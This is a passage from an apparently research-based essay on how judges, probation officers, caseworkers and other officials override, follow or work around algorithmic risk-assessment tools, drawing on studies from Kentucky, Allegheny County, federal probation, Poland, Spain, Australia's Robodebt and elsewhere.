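Kentucky's tool gave each defendant up to 24 points. A court officer telephoned the judge to describe the case and could mention whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight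 risk."

The law changed what judges were advised to do much more than it changed the information they had. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent without money bail. To match existing practice, the law would have had to recommend release without money bail only for defendants who scored below 4 points, instead of below 14.

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Relative to high-risk cases, decisions without money bail became about 50 percent more common at low and moderate risk. For cases just below the 14-point line, the increase was about 40 percent.

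Part of this increase might have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Comparing the jump in judges' decisions at that line before and after the law implied that they had already been using the level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases to the recommendation itself. She also checked people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. The low-risk level gave judges no new information about them, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

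Her explanation is that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less costly to the judge. Let p be the chance that a defendant commits misconduct if released without money bail, and m the criticism the judge then expects. Let q be the chance that the defendant cannot pay money bail and stays in jail, and d the cost of that to the judge. The judge sets money bail when

p × m > q × d

Suppose p is 20 percent, m is 10, q is 50 percent and d is 3. The expected cost is 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can tell critics that the legislature recommended release, m might fall to 7. The expected cost of release is then 1.4, so the judge releases the defendant, although the defendant's risk has not changed.

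Albright did not measure blame directly, and Kentucky's judges may instead have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. But other evidence fits her account. She cites reports that New York judges, after attempts at bail reform, routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people. She also cites Hausman (2024), which found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

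Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual rate of following these recommendations soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice has no one to share the blame with if that person commits misconduct, which matters most during a campaign.

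### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied the same law over a longer period. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways." Albright's data end in June 2013, so the effect Albright measured may have been partly temporary. If judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, the protection from blame either weakened over time or mattered less to them than their own views on bail.

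Judges also differed in how closely they followed the new recommendations. In an earlier version of her paper, Albright found that these differences widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores avoided money bail. The law recommended the same treatment for both, so the wider gap came from judges' decisions about whether to follow the recommendations.

### Young defendants in Virginia

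Sentencing judges may pursue several aims, including punishment in proportion to blame, so their overrides are harder to classify as right or wrong. Virginia gives its sentencing judges a tool that recommends whether to divert a person convicted of a felony from jail or prison. They overrode 57 percent of recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of those against it, according to Stevenson and Doleac's figures, cited in *Risk Assessment as Policy*. By contrast, the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode harsh recommendations far more often than lenient ones. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, found that Virginia's judges varied widely in how they used the tool and disagreed over whether it belonged in sentencing.

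*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the risk assessment tool, but with no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. Judges systematically departed from the tool's recommendations, which suggests they had aims other than preventing crime.

One such aim was leniency toward the young. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider the young less to blame. A judge who gives a nineteen-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may still accept the tool's estimate of the risk. Many of these sentences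 would count as errors if they were judged by reoffending alone, as Angelova and colleagues judged bail decisions by misconduct.

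## Agency records from probation and child welfare

Probation and child welfare agencies also keep records of overrides, which give mixed evidence on whether human discretion improves decisions. When federal probation officers overrode their tool's risk levels, their changes mostly made the levels less accurate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault gave child welfare workers wrong scores for more than a year, but they often made the decision that the correct score would have supported.

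### Federal probation officers

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under federal supervision whom officers first assessed with the PCRA between August 2012 and July 2017. The PCRA's 15 items cover matters such as criminal record, employment and drug use, and add up to a score from 0 to 18. A score of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. People at higher levels get closer supervision.

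Officers overrode the risk level for 27,480 people, or 10.6 percent. Slightly over half of these were policy overrides, which the federal courts allow only for people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long records. The rest were discretionary overrides, which the officer must fully justify in writing. A supervisor must approve both kinds.

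About 99 percent of the overrides raised a person's level. They moved some 17,000 people to the high level, which grew from about 22,000 to about 39,000 people. Yet 16.9 percent of the people at the high level after an override had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9 percent of everyone in the study.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|---|
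| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

These figures cover only people whose level an officer changed. The other nine-tenths kept their original levels, so the loss of accuracy across the whole caseload must have been smaller.

Overrides for sex offences involved the least individual judgement and had the worst result. Officers put 93 percent of the people with these overrides at the high level. A level that nearly everyone shares can hardly separate those who will have a new arrest from those who will not, so the AUC is almost bound to fall close to 0.5. Officers believed that a general tool might not work for people convicted of sex offences, and many preferred to be cautious. But Cohen and colleagues cite research that found the PCRA does predict new offences in this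 group, and that many of them have fewer new arrests than other people under supervision. The courts have since told officers to finish a thorough background investigation before they set a level.

Discretionary overrides did less damage. Officers most often justified them by citing drug or alcohol problems (25 percent), mental health (14 percent), violence (12 percent) and failure to comply with supervision (12 percent). More than half of the reasons were factors the PCRA already counts. Unless the person's problem was worse than the points reflected, these officers were double counting, which Agarwal and his co-authors also found among radiologists.

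Officers made some overrides for reasons other than predicted risk. In about 9 percent of the discretionary cases, they mentioned electronic location monitoring, which takes up more of their time whatever the person's risk. The officers may only have been recording a heavier workload, but using AUC to evaluate these decisions means counting them as bad forecasts.

### Similar results in Canada and Ohio

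Cohen and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, most of them Canadian. Wormith and co-authors (2012) examined about 26,000 people assessed with a tool called the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. Officials overrode the risk level for 35 percent of those convicted of sex crimes and 15 percent of the others. Overall, they raised the level for 14.9 percent and lowered it for 1.6 percent. The adjusted levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the originals.

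Guay and Parent (2018) studied the same tool in a sample of 3,646 people, where officials overrode only 6.5 percent of the levels. Unusually, most of these overrides were downward, with 144 people moved to a lower level and 93 to a higher one. The AUC for the overridden group still fell. With only 237 people the result is not very precise, but it suggests that lowering risk levels can make them less accurate, just as raising them out of excessive caution can.

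McCafferty (2015) studied about 11,000 young people in Ohio, where officials had overridden 7 percent of the risk levels. Predictions were less accurate after the overrides, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the studies that Cohen and colleagues describe found that overrides improved prediction.

### When supervision changes the outcome

All these studies share a weakness because an override changes how officers treat the person. Suppose the tool rates a hundred people as low risk, but an officer knows that each has a 20 percent chance of a new arrest. The officer raises them to the high level, and frequent visits and drug tests bring the rate down to 7 percent. The records will show only seven arrests among a hundred people at the high level, so the overrides will look like mistakes even though they prevented 13 arrests.

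Closer supervision can also have the opposite effect. An officer who visits often is more likely to find drugs or a weapon, and the resulting arrest makes the override look more justified than it was. The federal study left out arrests for technical violations, such as missing an appointment, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Downward overrides are also hard to evaluate for this reason, since lighter supervision might let some people reoffend who otherwise would not have.

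Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15.0 percent whether they grouped people by original or adjusted level. This does not answer the objection, because both figures are based on the same arrests among the same people and would be identical even if supervision had prevented many offences.

Their more useful comparison paired people whose levels officers had overridden with people whose levels officers had left alone. The people in each pair were of the same sex and similar in age, race, judicial district and PCRA scores. At the same final level, the odds of a new arrest were nearly 60 percent lower for the overridden people. The published regression implies that about 38 percent of the matched people who scored high had a new arrest, against 16.9 percent of those whom officers had moved to the high level. Both groups were at the same supervision level, so the intensity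 of supervision cannot easily explain the gap. Most people whom officers moved to the high level were clearly less dangerous than people who had scored high.

They might still have been more dangerous than their original level suggested.

| Original level | New arrest, overridden people | New arrest, matched people who kept this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | about 6% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | about 17% |
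| Moderate | 27.9% | about 28% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded regression coefficients. The two groups had almost the same arrest rates. The federal records fit both possible explanations: either the officers had no useful private information and picked people of ordinary risk for their level, or they picked somewhat riskier people and closer supervision brought the rate back down.

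### Parole officers in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper on people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, supports the second explanation. Georgia's tool scores parolees from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The paper focuses on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off. Officers chose closer supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

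Within three years, 55 percent of the people with an upward override had a new arrest, compared with 62 percent of those whose officers followed the tool and 63 percent of those with a downward override. After various statistical adjustments, upward overrides were associated with an arrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Downward overrides were not associated with a significant difference, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase of one or two points.

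The design is weaker than the paper suggests. The main regression compares people who had an override with people who did not, and restricting it to scores near a cut-off does not help much, because an officer still chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell say parolees were assigned to officers at random. If so, they could have compared the parolees of officers who override often with those of officers who seldom do, much as Angelova and colleagues compared strict and lenient bail judges.

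The groups also differed from the start. People with an upward override had more convictions for violence. The researchers argue that these people were riskier, so the true benefit of closer supervision must be even larger. But the same people were about a year older on average and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies and drug offences, which would normally predict fewer new arrests. Some of the difference in new arrests may therefore be due to how the groups already differed, rather than to closer supervision. One of the two researchers works for the agency that supervises these parolees.

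Even if the whole effect is real, it is evidence only that close supervision works, because supervision might have prevented as many arrests among parolees chosen at random. Evidence that officers know who needs close supervision would have to show that it helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same scores.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's hotline workers began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The first version predicted each child's risk of being removed from home and of being reported to the hotline again. It scored each risk from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the family. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

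For about the first year and a half, some of these scores were wrong. The database sometimes returned a zero in place of the real figure for a family's history, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. The county fixed the fault and let researchers study what had happened. No agency could ethically show workers wrong scores on purpose, but here researchers could calculate the score each family should have had and compare it with the one on the worker's screen.

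The errors were common, though most were small. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined 10,946 referrals in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and correct in the rest. The flag was missing from 69 percent of the referrals that should have had it, and appeared by mistake in only 41 referrals.

In an earlier paper with the same main title, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate families that should have had a flag whether or not it appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

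The investigations suggest that the workers were right to be concerned. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, the county provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15 percent of the rest. The county's own staff decided who received services, so this is not a fully independent check.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged families and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, so they may have resisted the mistaken flags somewhat. But they may still have given those flags too much weight. When Fogliato and colleagues compared families with similar true scores, those with a mistaken flag were more likely to be investigated than those without one, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. With only 41 cases, the evidence of automation bias is weak.

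The fault was also not a true experiment, because it did not affect families at random. A false zero changed the data only where the true figure was not zero, which meant families with a history. Families whose displayed score was too low turned out to need services more often than families with the same true score and no error, so the workers may have been responding to dangers that even the corrected score did not capture. The records are good evidence that workers did not follow the tool blindly, but they do not show how much a wrong score changes a decision.

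De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Workers still heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. The second condition may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived.

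Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern when people miscalculated the sentences recommended by the state's guidelines. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Bushway and co-authors (2012) found that judges gave milder sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. So officials do not always catch errors that make a case look less serious than it is.

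### Did workers reduce racial disparities?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. They assumed the tool would order an investigation for every child with a score of 15 or more, a threshold that would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered.

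| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The gap for the tool alone depends on the cut-off, and 15 gives one of the largest. But workers had a smaller gap at every cut-off the researchers tried from 10 upwards. This was true even though some of their departures from the tool widened the gap, because they investigated some Black children who would not have been investigated under the tool alone and left alone some white children who would have been.

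One reason may be that workers disregarded old records that raised a family's score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research team, describes a worker who looked at criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

The county questioned the data behind these figures rather than the idea. On 27 April 2022, just before the conference at which the paper appeared, it sent the researchers an updated dataset and new instructions for preparing it. Two days later, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities..."* that they had repeated every calculation. Some minor results changed, but the main result was still that the tool alone would have produced a larger racial gap than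 the workers did.

The same team checked its own work in two days, so the check offers limited reassurance. Fogliato and colleagues provide better support, using the scores that workers actually saw. They estimated a racial gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 points for the workers. The gap between families in poor neighbourhoods and other families was 11 points for the tool alone and 1 point for the workers.

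The comparison is with letting the tool decide alone, which the county says it has never done. The racial gap in workers' decisions changed little after the tool was introduced. Cheng and colleagues found that it narrowed slightly, and Fogliato and colleagues found no change. For most of the period, Cheng and colleagues also had to compare decisions with corrected scores that the workers had never seen, so some of the apparent overrides were not responses to the tool.

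A smaller gap is not necessarily better for children, either. If one group faces more danger, investigating both at the same rate could leave some children in that group unprotected. But if reports against Black families are more often unfounded, even a 9-point gap may be too large. Cheng and colleagues accept that a difference can be justified, and they found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did. They argue that workers were pursuing other goals, such as keeping a child safe now, rather than trying to predict a removal within two years.

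The county replaced the tool's first version in November 2018. The second version dropped data on families' receipt of public assistance, added birth records, and was still in use when Cheng and colleagues published their study in 2022. All the decisions counted above were made before the change, so they are not direct evidence of how workers use the second version.

### Why the two sets of records disagree

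The Allegheny workers had more to add to their tool's score than the federal officers did. The tool did not use the content of the call, such as a teacher's account of a bruise or a neighbour's complaint about noise. The workers could also see the correct history when the tool had a false one. The officers may have known just as much about the people they supervised, but their score already accounted for most of the reasons they wrote down.

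The tools also made different kinds of errors. Anyone with the right file can find a false zero, just as they can find that a prosecutor has already dropped a charge. The PCRA was working as designed, so its errors were low scores for people who went on to reoffend and high scores for people who did not, which are much harder to spot in advance. An official who is good at noticing when a tool is broken may therefore be unable to improve on the results of a tool that works.

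The direction of the errors also mattered. In Allegheny County, displayed scores were more than twice as likely to be too low as too high, so a generally cautious worker would have corrected more errors than they created. In a probation office, officers with the same caution move thousands of low-risk people to the high level. But caution alone cannot explain the Allegheny results, because among families with similar displayed scores, workers investigated those whose scores were too low about twice as often as the others.

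The researchers also measured success differently. Cohen and colleagues tested whether adjusted levels predicted arrests. The Allegheny researchers examined whether workers' decisions fitted the corrected score, led to services or narrowed a racial gap. The Allegheny workers would also have done worse than the tool if they had been judged only by how well they predicted the outcomes it was designed to predict. Federal officers might have looked better if researchers had measured what happened after closer supervision, as Assamidanov and Powell did for parole officers.

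None of these records measures whether people fared better than they would have under the tool's recommendation. The Colorado trial came closer, because Grimon and Mills could compare hospital visits between randomly chosen groups of children. A probation service could do something similar by randomly choosing which of its officers' proposed overrides to carry out. It would then learn whether the people the officers singled out were more likely to reoffend, and whether closer supervision prevented it.

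## What keeps officials from overriding

Federal probation officers and staff at Polish job centres were both allowed to override their tools, but the officers changed about one risk level in ten and the job centre staff fewer than one result in a hundred. Interviews, audits, inquiries and lawsuits can help explain such differences, because they record what officials must enter on forms, what their managers count and what they fear. They are poor evidence of how common each obstacle is, because reporters and lawyers look for cases that went wrong, and officials who agree to an interview may not be typical.

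### Extra work for disagreeing

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the software combined eight facts already on file with the answers to 16 questions from a counsellor's interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed were assigned to the third profile, which in practice offered most of them nothing. They had no right of appeal, so their main protection was the counsellor's power to change the profile.

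A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect the changes. According to ministry figures, 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but together they had changed only 0.58 percent of profiles. At that rate, a counsellor who profiled the average caseload of 234 people would change one or two profiles.

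Counsellors were reluctant to overrule the profiling tool even when they were critical of it. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also reports that staff were critical of the algorithm, and attributes their reluctance to overrule it partly to government policy and to how the offices were organised.

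Officials also had little time. One understaffed office estimated that each interview took about seven minutes and saw 60 to 70 people a day, so interviews alone took at least seven hours. If a written justification took five minutes, changing one profile in ten would have added about half an hour a day. The statute, as quoted by Poland's constitutional court (the Trybunał Konstytucyjny), defined a profile as the range of help suited to a person's needs. In 2015, 69 percent of the interviews meant to establish those needs lasted four minutes or less.

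The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends what action officials could consider next, according to the department's account quoted in a decision by the data protection regulator, the ICO. The immigration law website EIN, relying on the Guardian's reporting of training documents, says that officials must write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons if they reject a recommendation, but need not explain accepting one.

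Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the documents through freedom of information requests, also notes that officials can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. This may make rejection feel less final, but it also leaves less time to correct a recommendation that an official accepted too quickly. The group complained to the ICO in August 2025, and the annexes to its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* include the caseworker manual and a training guide. According to Eastern Eye (2024), the government responds to such criticism by saying that a human official reviews every recommendation. That may well be true, but agreeing with a recommendation still takes the official less work than rejecting it.

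A little algebra shows how an unequal demand for reasons affects even an official with no preference for or against the tool. Let q be the official's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, B the importance they attach to avoiding a wrong decision, and c the burden of writing reasons. Accepting has an expected cost of qB. Rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − q)B + c. The official therefore rejects the recommendation only if

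q > 1/2 + c/(2B)

Suppose an official values a right decision over a wrong one at 10 points, and counts the effort of writing reasons for an override as 4 points. The official will then override only when more than 70 percent sure that the tool is wrong, so a recommendation that the official thinks is 60 percent likely to be wrong will stand. If accepting a recommendation required equally laborious reasons, the effort would be the same either way, and the official would reject any recommendation that seemed more likely to be wrong than right.

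Requiring officials to explain overrides in writing, but not acceptances, may discourage overrides based on weak hunches. This could improve decisions, since most of the bail judges whom Angelova and her colleagues studied made worse decisions when they overrode their tool. But writing an explanation is a greater burden when an official is tired or busy, so an official with a strong reason to override may do so on a quiet day but not during a backlog. Unexplained acceptances also leave a court with little evidence that anybody considered the person's case.

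### Who gets the blame

For *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), Sarah Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail, use a tool to calculate a risk score, and recommend release or detention to the court. They may depart from the tool's recommendation if they give the court a short written reason.

Several officers overrode the tool to protect themselves. One recommended against bond for people charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, so that the judge would have to take responsibility for any release. Another did the same for people charged with sexual offences against children because of "the optics of the charge," while acknowledging that they often had no record. Prosecutors had blamed officers at one agency for the tool's recommendations so often that the agency began printing a disclaimer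 on every report, stating that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect any staff member's opinion.

Fear of blame can therefore lead officials to override a tool. It made these officers harsher, and they overrode a tool that recommended release. The same fear would have given them a reason to agree with the tool if it had recommended detention. Albright also attributes the behavior of Kentucky's judges to fear of blame.

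Spanish police have used the VioGén software since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the woman's circumstances and the man, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the Barcelona organisation Eticas reported that officers kept the calculated level in about 95 percent of cases. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024.

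It is unclear why Spanish officers rarely change the score. They can only raise it, and officers afraid of making a mistake might be expected to do so often. A low score may reassure them, or help them defend their decision if the man attacks again. Raising the risk level also commits the police to checks and patrols that a small station may lack the staff to carry out. Or officers may have agreed with the score because it was usually right.

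Individual cases give more reason for concern. The New York Times described Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk after she reported a beating in Madrid in 2022. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The newspaper also cited a judicial review of 98 women who were killed after going through the system, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk. Because the review covered only women who were killed, it can't show how often a low rating is wrong. Estimating that would also require counting the women with low ratings who were not attacked again.

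A low score does not protect the state from liability, either. In 2020 Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to compensate the family of Stefany González Escarramán, whose partner killed her in 2016 after the police form put her in the lowest category of risk. In early 2025 the ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which abolished that category, so every reported case now counts as at least low risk. But a woman whom the software underrates by two levels still depends on an officer willing to raise the rating.

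### Targets and discipline

An employer can also count how often staff disagree with an algorithm and penalise them for it. The best-known allegations of this concern nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The American insurer UnitedHealth acquired the tool when it bought naviHealth, and used it in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers administer publicly funded health cover. The employees worked on decisions about a public benefit, though they were not public officials.

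In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used a prediction tool, nH Predict, in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care that patients still needed. They also allege that the company told employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the tool predicted and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. The medical news site STAT had reported the target earlier that month, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

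If the target existed as alleged, it left almost no room for judgement. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an employee's whole caseload, 20 such patients would have 400 predicted days in total, with a margin of four days. An employee who extended one patient's care by five days would have to cut at least one day from other patients' care.

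The families also allege, based on how often appeals succeed, that nH Predict is wrong more than 90 percent of the time. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals, and at least 18 would succeed. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 refusals could have a much lower error rate. They could also include many mistakes that patients were too sick to contest.

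In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence. The court did not decide whether the allegations about the tool, the target or the firings are true.

Virginia's limit on pretrial officers is milder and better documented. State guidelines tell them not to override more than 15 percent of the tool's recommendations. One officer who overrode it freely told Riley that the state had questioned him and reviewed his rate from time to time, but never punished him. Another, in a neighbouring area, thought nobody should override the tool at all, because always following it would give the best results. Officials under the same rule can therefore use very different amounts of discretion.

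### No authority left

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person would receive each week under a state Medicaid programme. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm. A nurse still visited and asked questions, but the software used some of the answers to put the person in a category, which determined the hours. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who had assessed her had no power to restore the hours.

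Unlike the other obstacles, this one would remain even if nurses were better trained or braver. It also removed the most likely way of catching mistakes. Litigation by Legal Aid of Arkansas revealed that the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The group's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, described an assessor who had recorded no foot problems for a man whose foot had been amputated. A nurse with authority over the hours would have had an immediate reason to question a result like that. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the system because the agency had not given the public proper notice of it, so the case did not establish a right to a nurse's judgement.

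Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed human checks on a much larger scale. The welfare agency had long compared people's tax records with the income they reported while on benefits. If the two differed, staff investigated, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to people and told them to explain the difference themselves. If they did not, software spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

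Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and correctly reported no income in the second half. The software would average her earnings over the whole year and count A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. This would produce a demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to. Anyone who checked the date of her last payslip could see the mistake.

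The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that removing the human element had been a key factor in the harm. The scheme pursued more than 400,000 people for debts they did not owe or that had no lawful basis. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 warning that the scheme was raising false debts, but it continued for almost three more years.

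Staff needed the authority to reject income averaging as well as the time to review each file. The government conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, so an officer who reviewed every file but averaged the income as instructed would still have issued the same unlawful demands.

### Sorted before an official looks

Officials may have no influence over which cases reach them, even if they have full authority over each one that does. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the Canadian government's first AI register, published in November 2025. About 86 percent were for government employees to use. The researchers found that many of the systems sort, rank or flag cases, and they argue that such systems move judgement from the final decision to an earlier stage, where software determines what deserves attention.

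One tool in the register, for example, finds employment insurance cases in which recalculating the benefit would make no difference. Suppose it marks 900 of 1,000 cases this way, and staff examine only the other 100. If the tool is wrong in 2 percent of the 900 cases, 18 people receive the wrong amount. Staff will never see those 18 cases, however carefully they examine the other 100, so their override rate will not reflect the errors.

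Another tool, at the border agency, draws on 28 banks of personal data to rank possible matches and flag travellers and goods as high risk. The register contains almost nothing about how officers interpret the flags. The flags might be suggestions, or they might trigger a mandatory search, which would leave officers much less discretion. Das and colleagues studied the register's wording and did not observe anyone at work, so they cannot tell how much discretion officers have lost. The register also doesn't list some tools under the names the public knows, including Chinook, which immigration staff use to process visa applications.

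The initial sorting of people into priority groups matters more when resources are scarce. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) model agencies that rank people in groups and serve the highest group first, as homelessness services often do. If there isn't enough money to serve everyone in a group, its members have an equal chance of receiving what remains.

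| Places available | Chance for the top group | Chance for the middle group | Chance for the bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 23 | 100% | 10% | 0% |

A caseworker's report, however eloquent, cannot help a client in the bottom group unless it moves the client into a higher one. If there are 35 places and one client moves from the bottom group to the top, only 14 places remain for the middle group, and the chance for each of its 30 members falls from 50 to about 47 percent. An alternative is to reserve a share of places for every group. If a fifth of the 35 places went to the bottom group, each member would have a 14 percent chance, and a caseworker's judgement about which of them to help would matter again. Moon and Guha's model shows why caseworkers might be tempted to change an answer on the form, but it contains no evidence about how they behave.

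### Ignoring the tool and working around it

Some officials ignore the tool. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk assessment for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and called it "useless" and "a waste of time."

Pruss attributes judges' disregard of the tool to how it was designed and used rather than to distrust of algorithms. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool until it did little more than suggest when a judge might want further information about an offender. Counties also had their own habits about requesting reports with that information, and the commission did not communicate the results to judges effectively. The judges kept their discretion mainly because the tool gave them little to accept or override. The study drew on 23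 interviews in one state, so it can identify these causes but cannot establish what share of American judges ignore their tools.

The child welfare workers in Allegheny County took their tool more seriously. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and her co-authors interviewed them and watched them work. The workers relied on what they had heard in the call and on their beliefs about what the tool could do, which they had often formed by watching scores change from case to case. They also felt pressure from the agency over how they used the score, so those who resisted wrong scores may have worried about how disagreeing would look.

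Other officials formally follow the recommendation but adjust the answers that produce it. One pretrial officer in Riley's study described going back to the questions on employment and drug use when a defendant was near a cutoff, changing the answers to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new answers if they seemed legitimate. The definitions are loose enough to allow this. At one Virginia agency, an officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, while a colleague required 30 and excluded odd jobs.

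Polish counsellors had similar discretion. They did not show people the list of permitted answers, which did not include homelessness as a reason for being out of work. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she recorded "too much competition" if a homeless person's problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. Although counsellors seldom overruled the computer, they routinely made consequential choices that the person concerned could not see, with no legal rule to guide them.

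In homelessness services, too, people disagree with tools in ways they cannot express by overriding a recommendation. Tzu-Sheng Kuo and co-authors (2023) asked county workers, service providers and unhoused people about an algorithm that ranks applicants for scarce housing. Participants criticised its objective, its data and how the county used it. A worker who thinks the tool measures the wrong kind of need would have to override it for nearly everyone.

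Riley classes all such interventions as overrides and distinguishes them partly by the traces they leave. In Virginia, the main ones compare as follows.

| What the officer does | Record of the officer's intervention | Counts towards the 15 percent limit |
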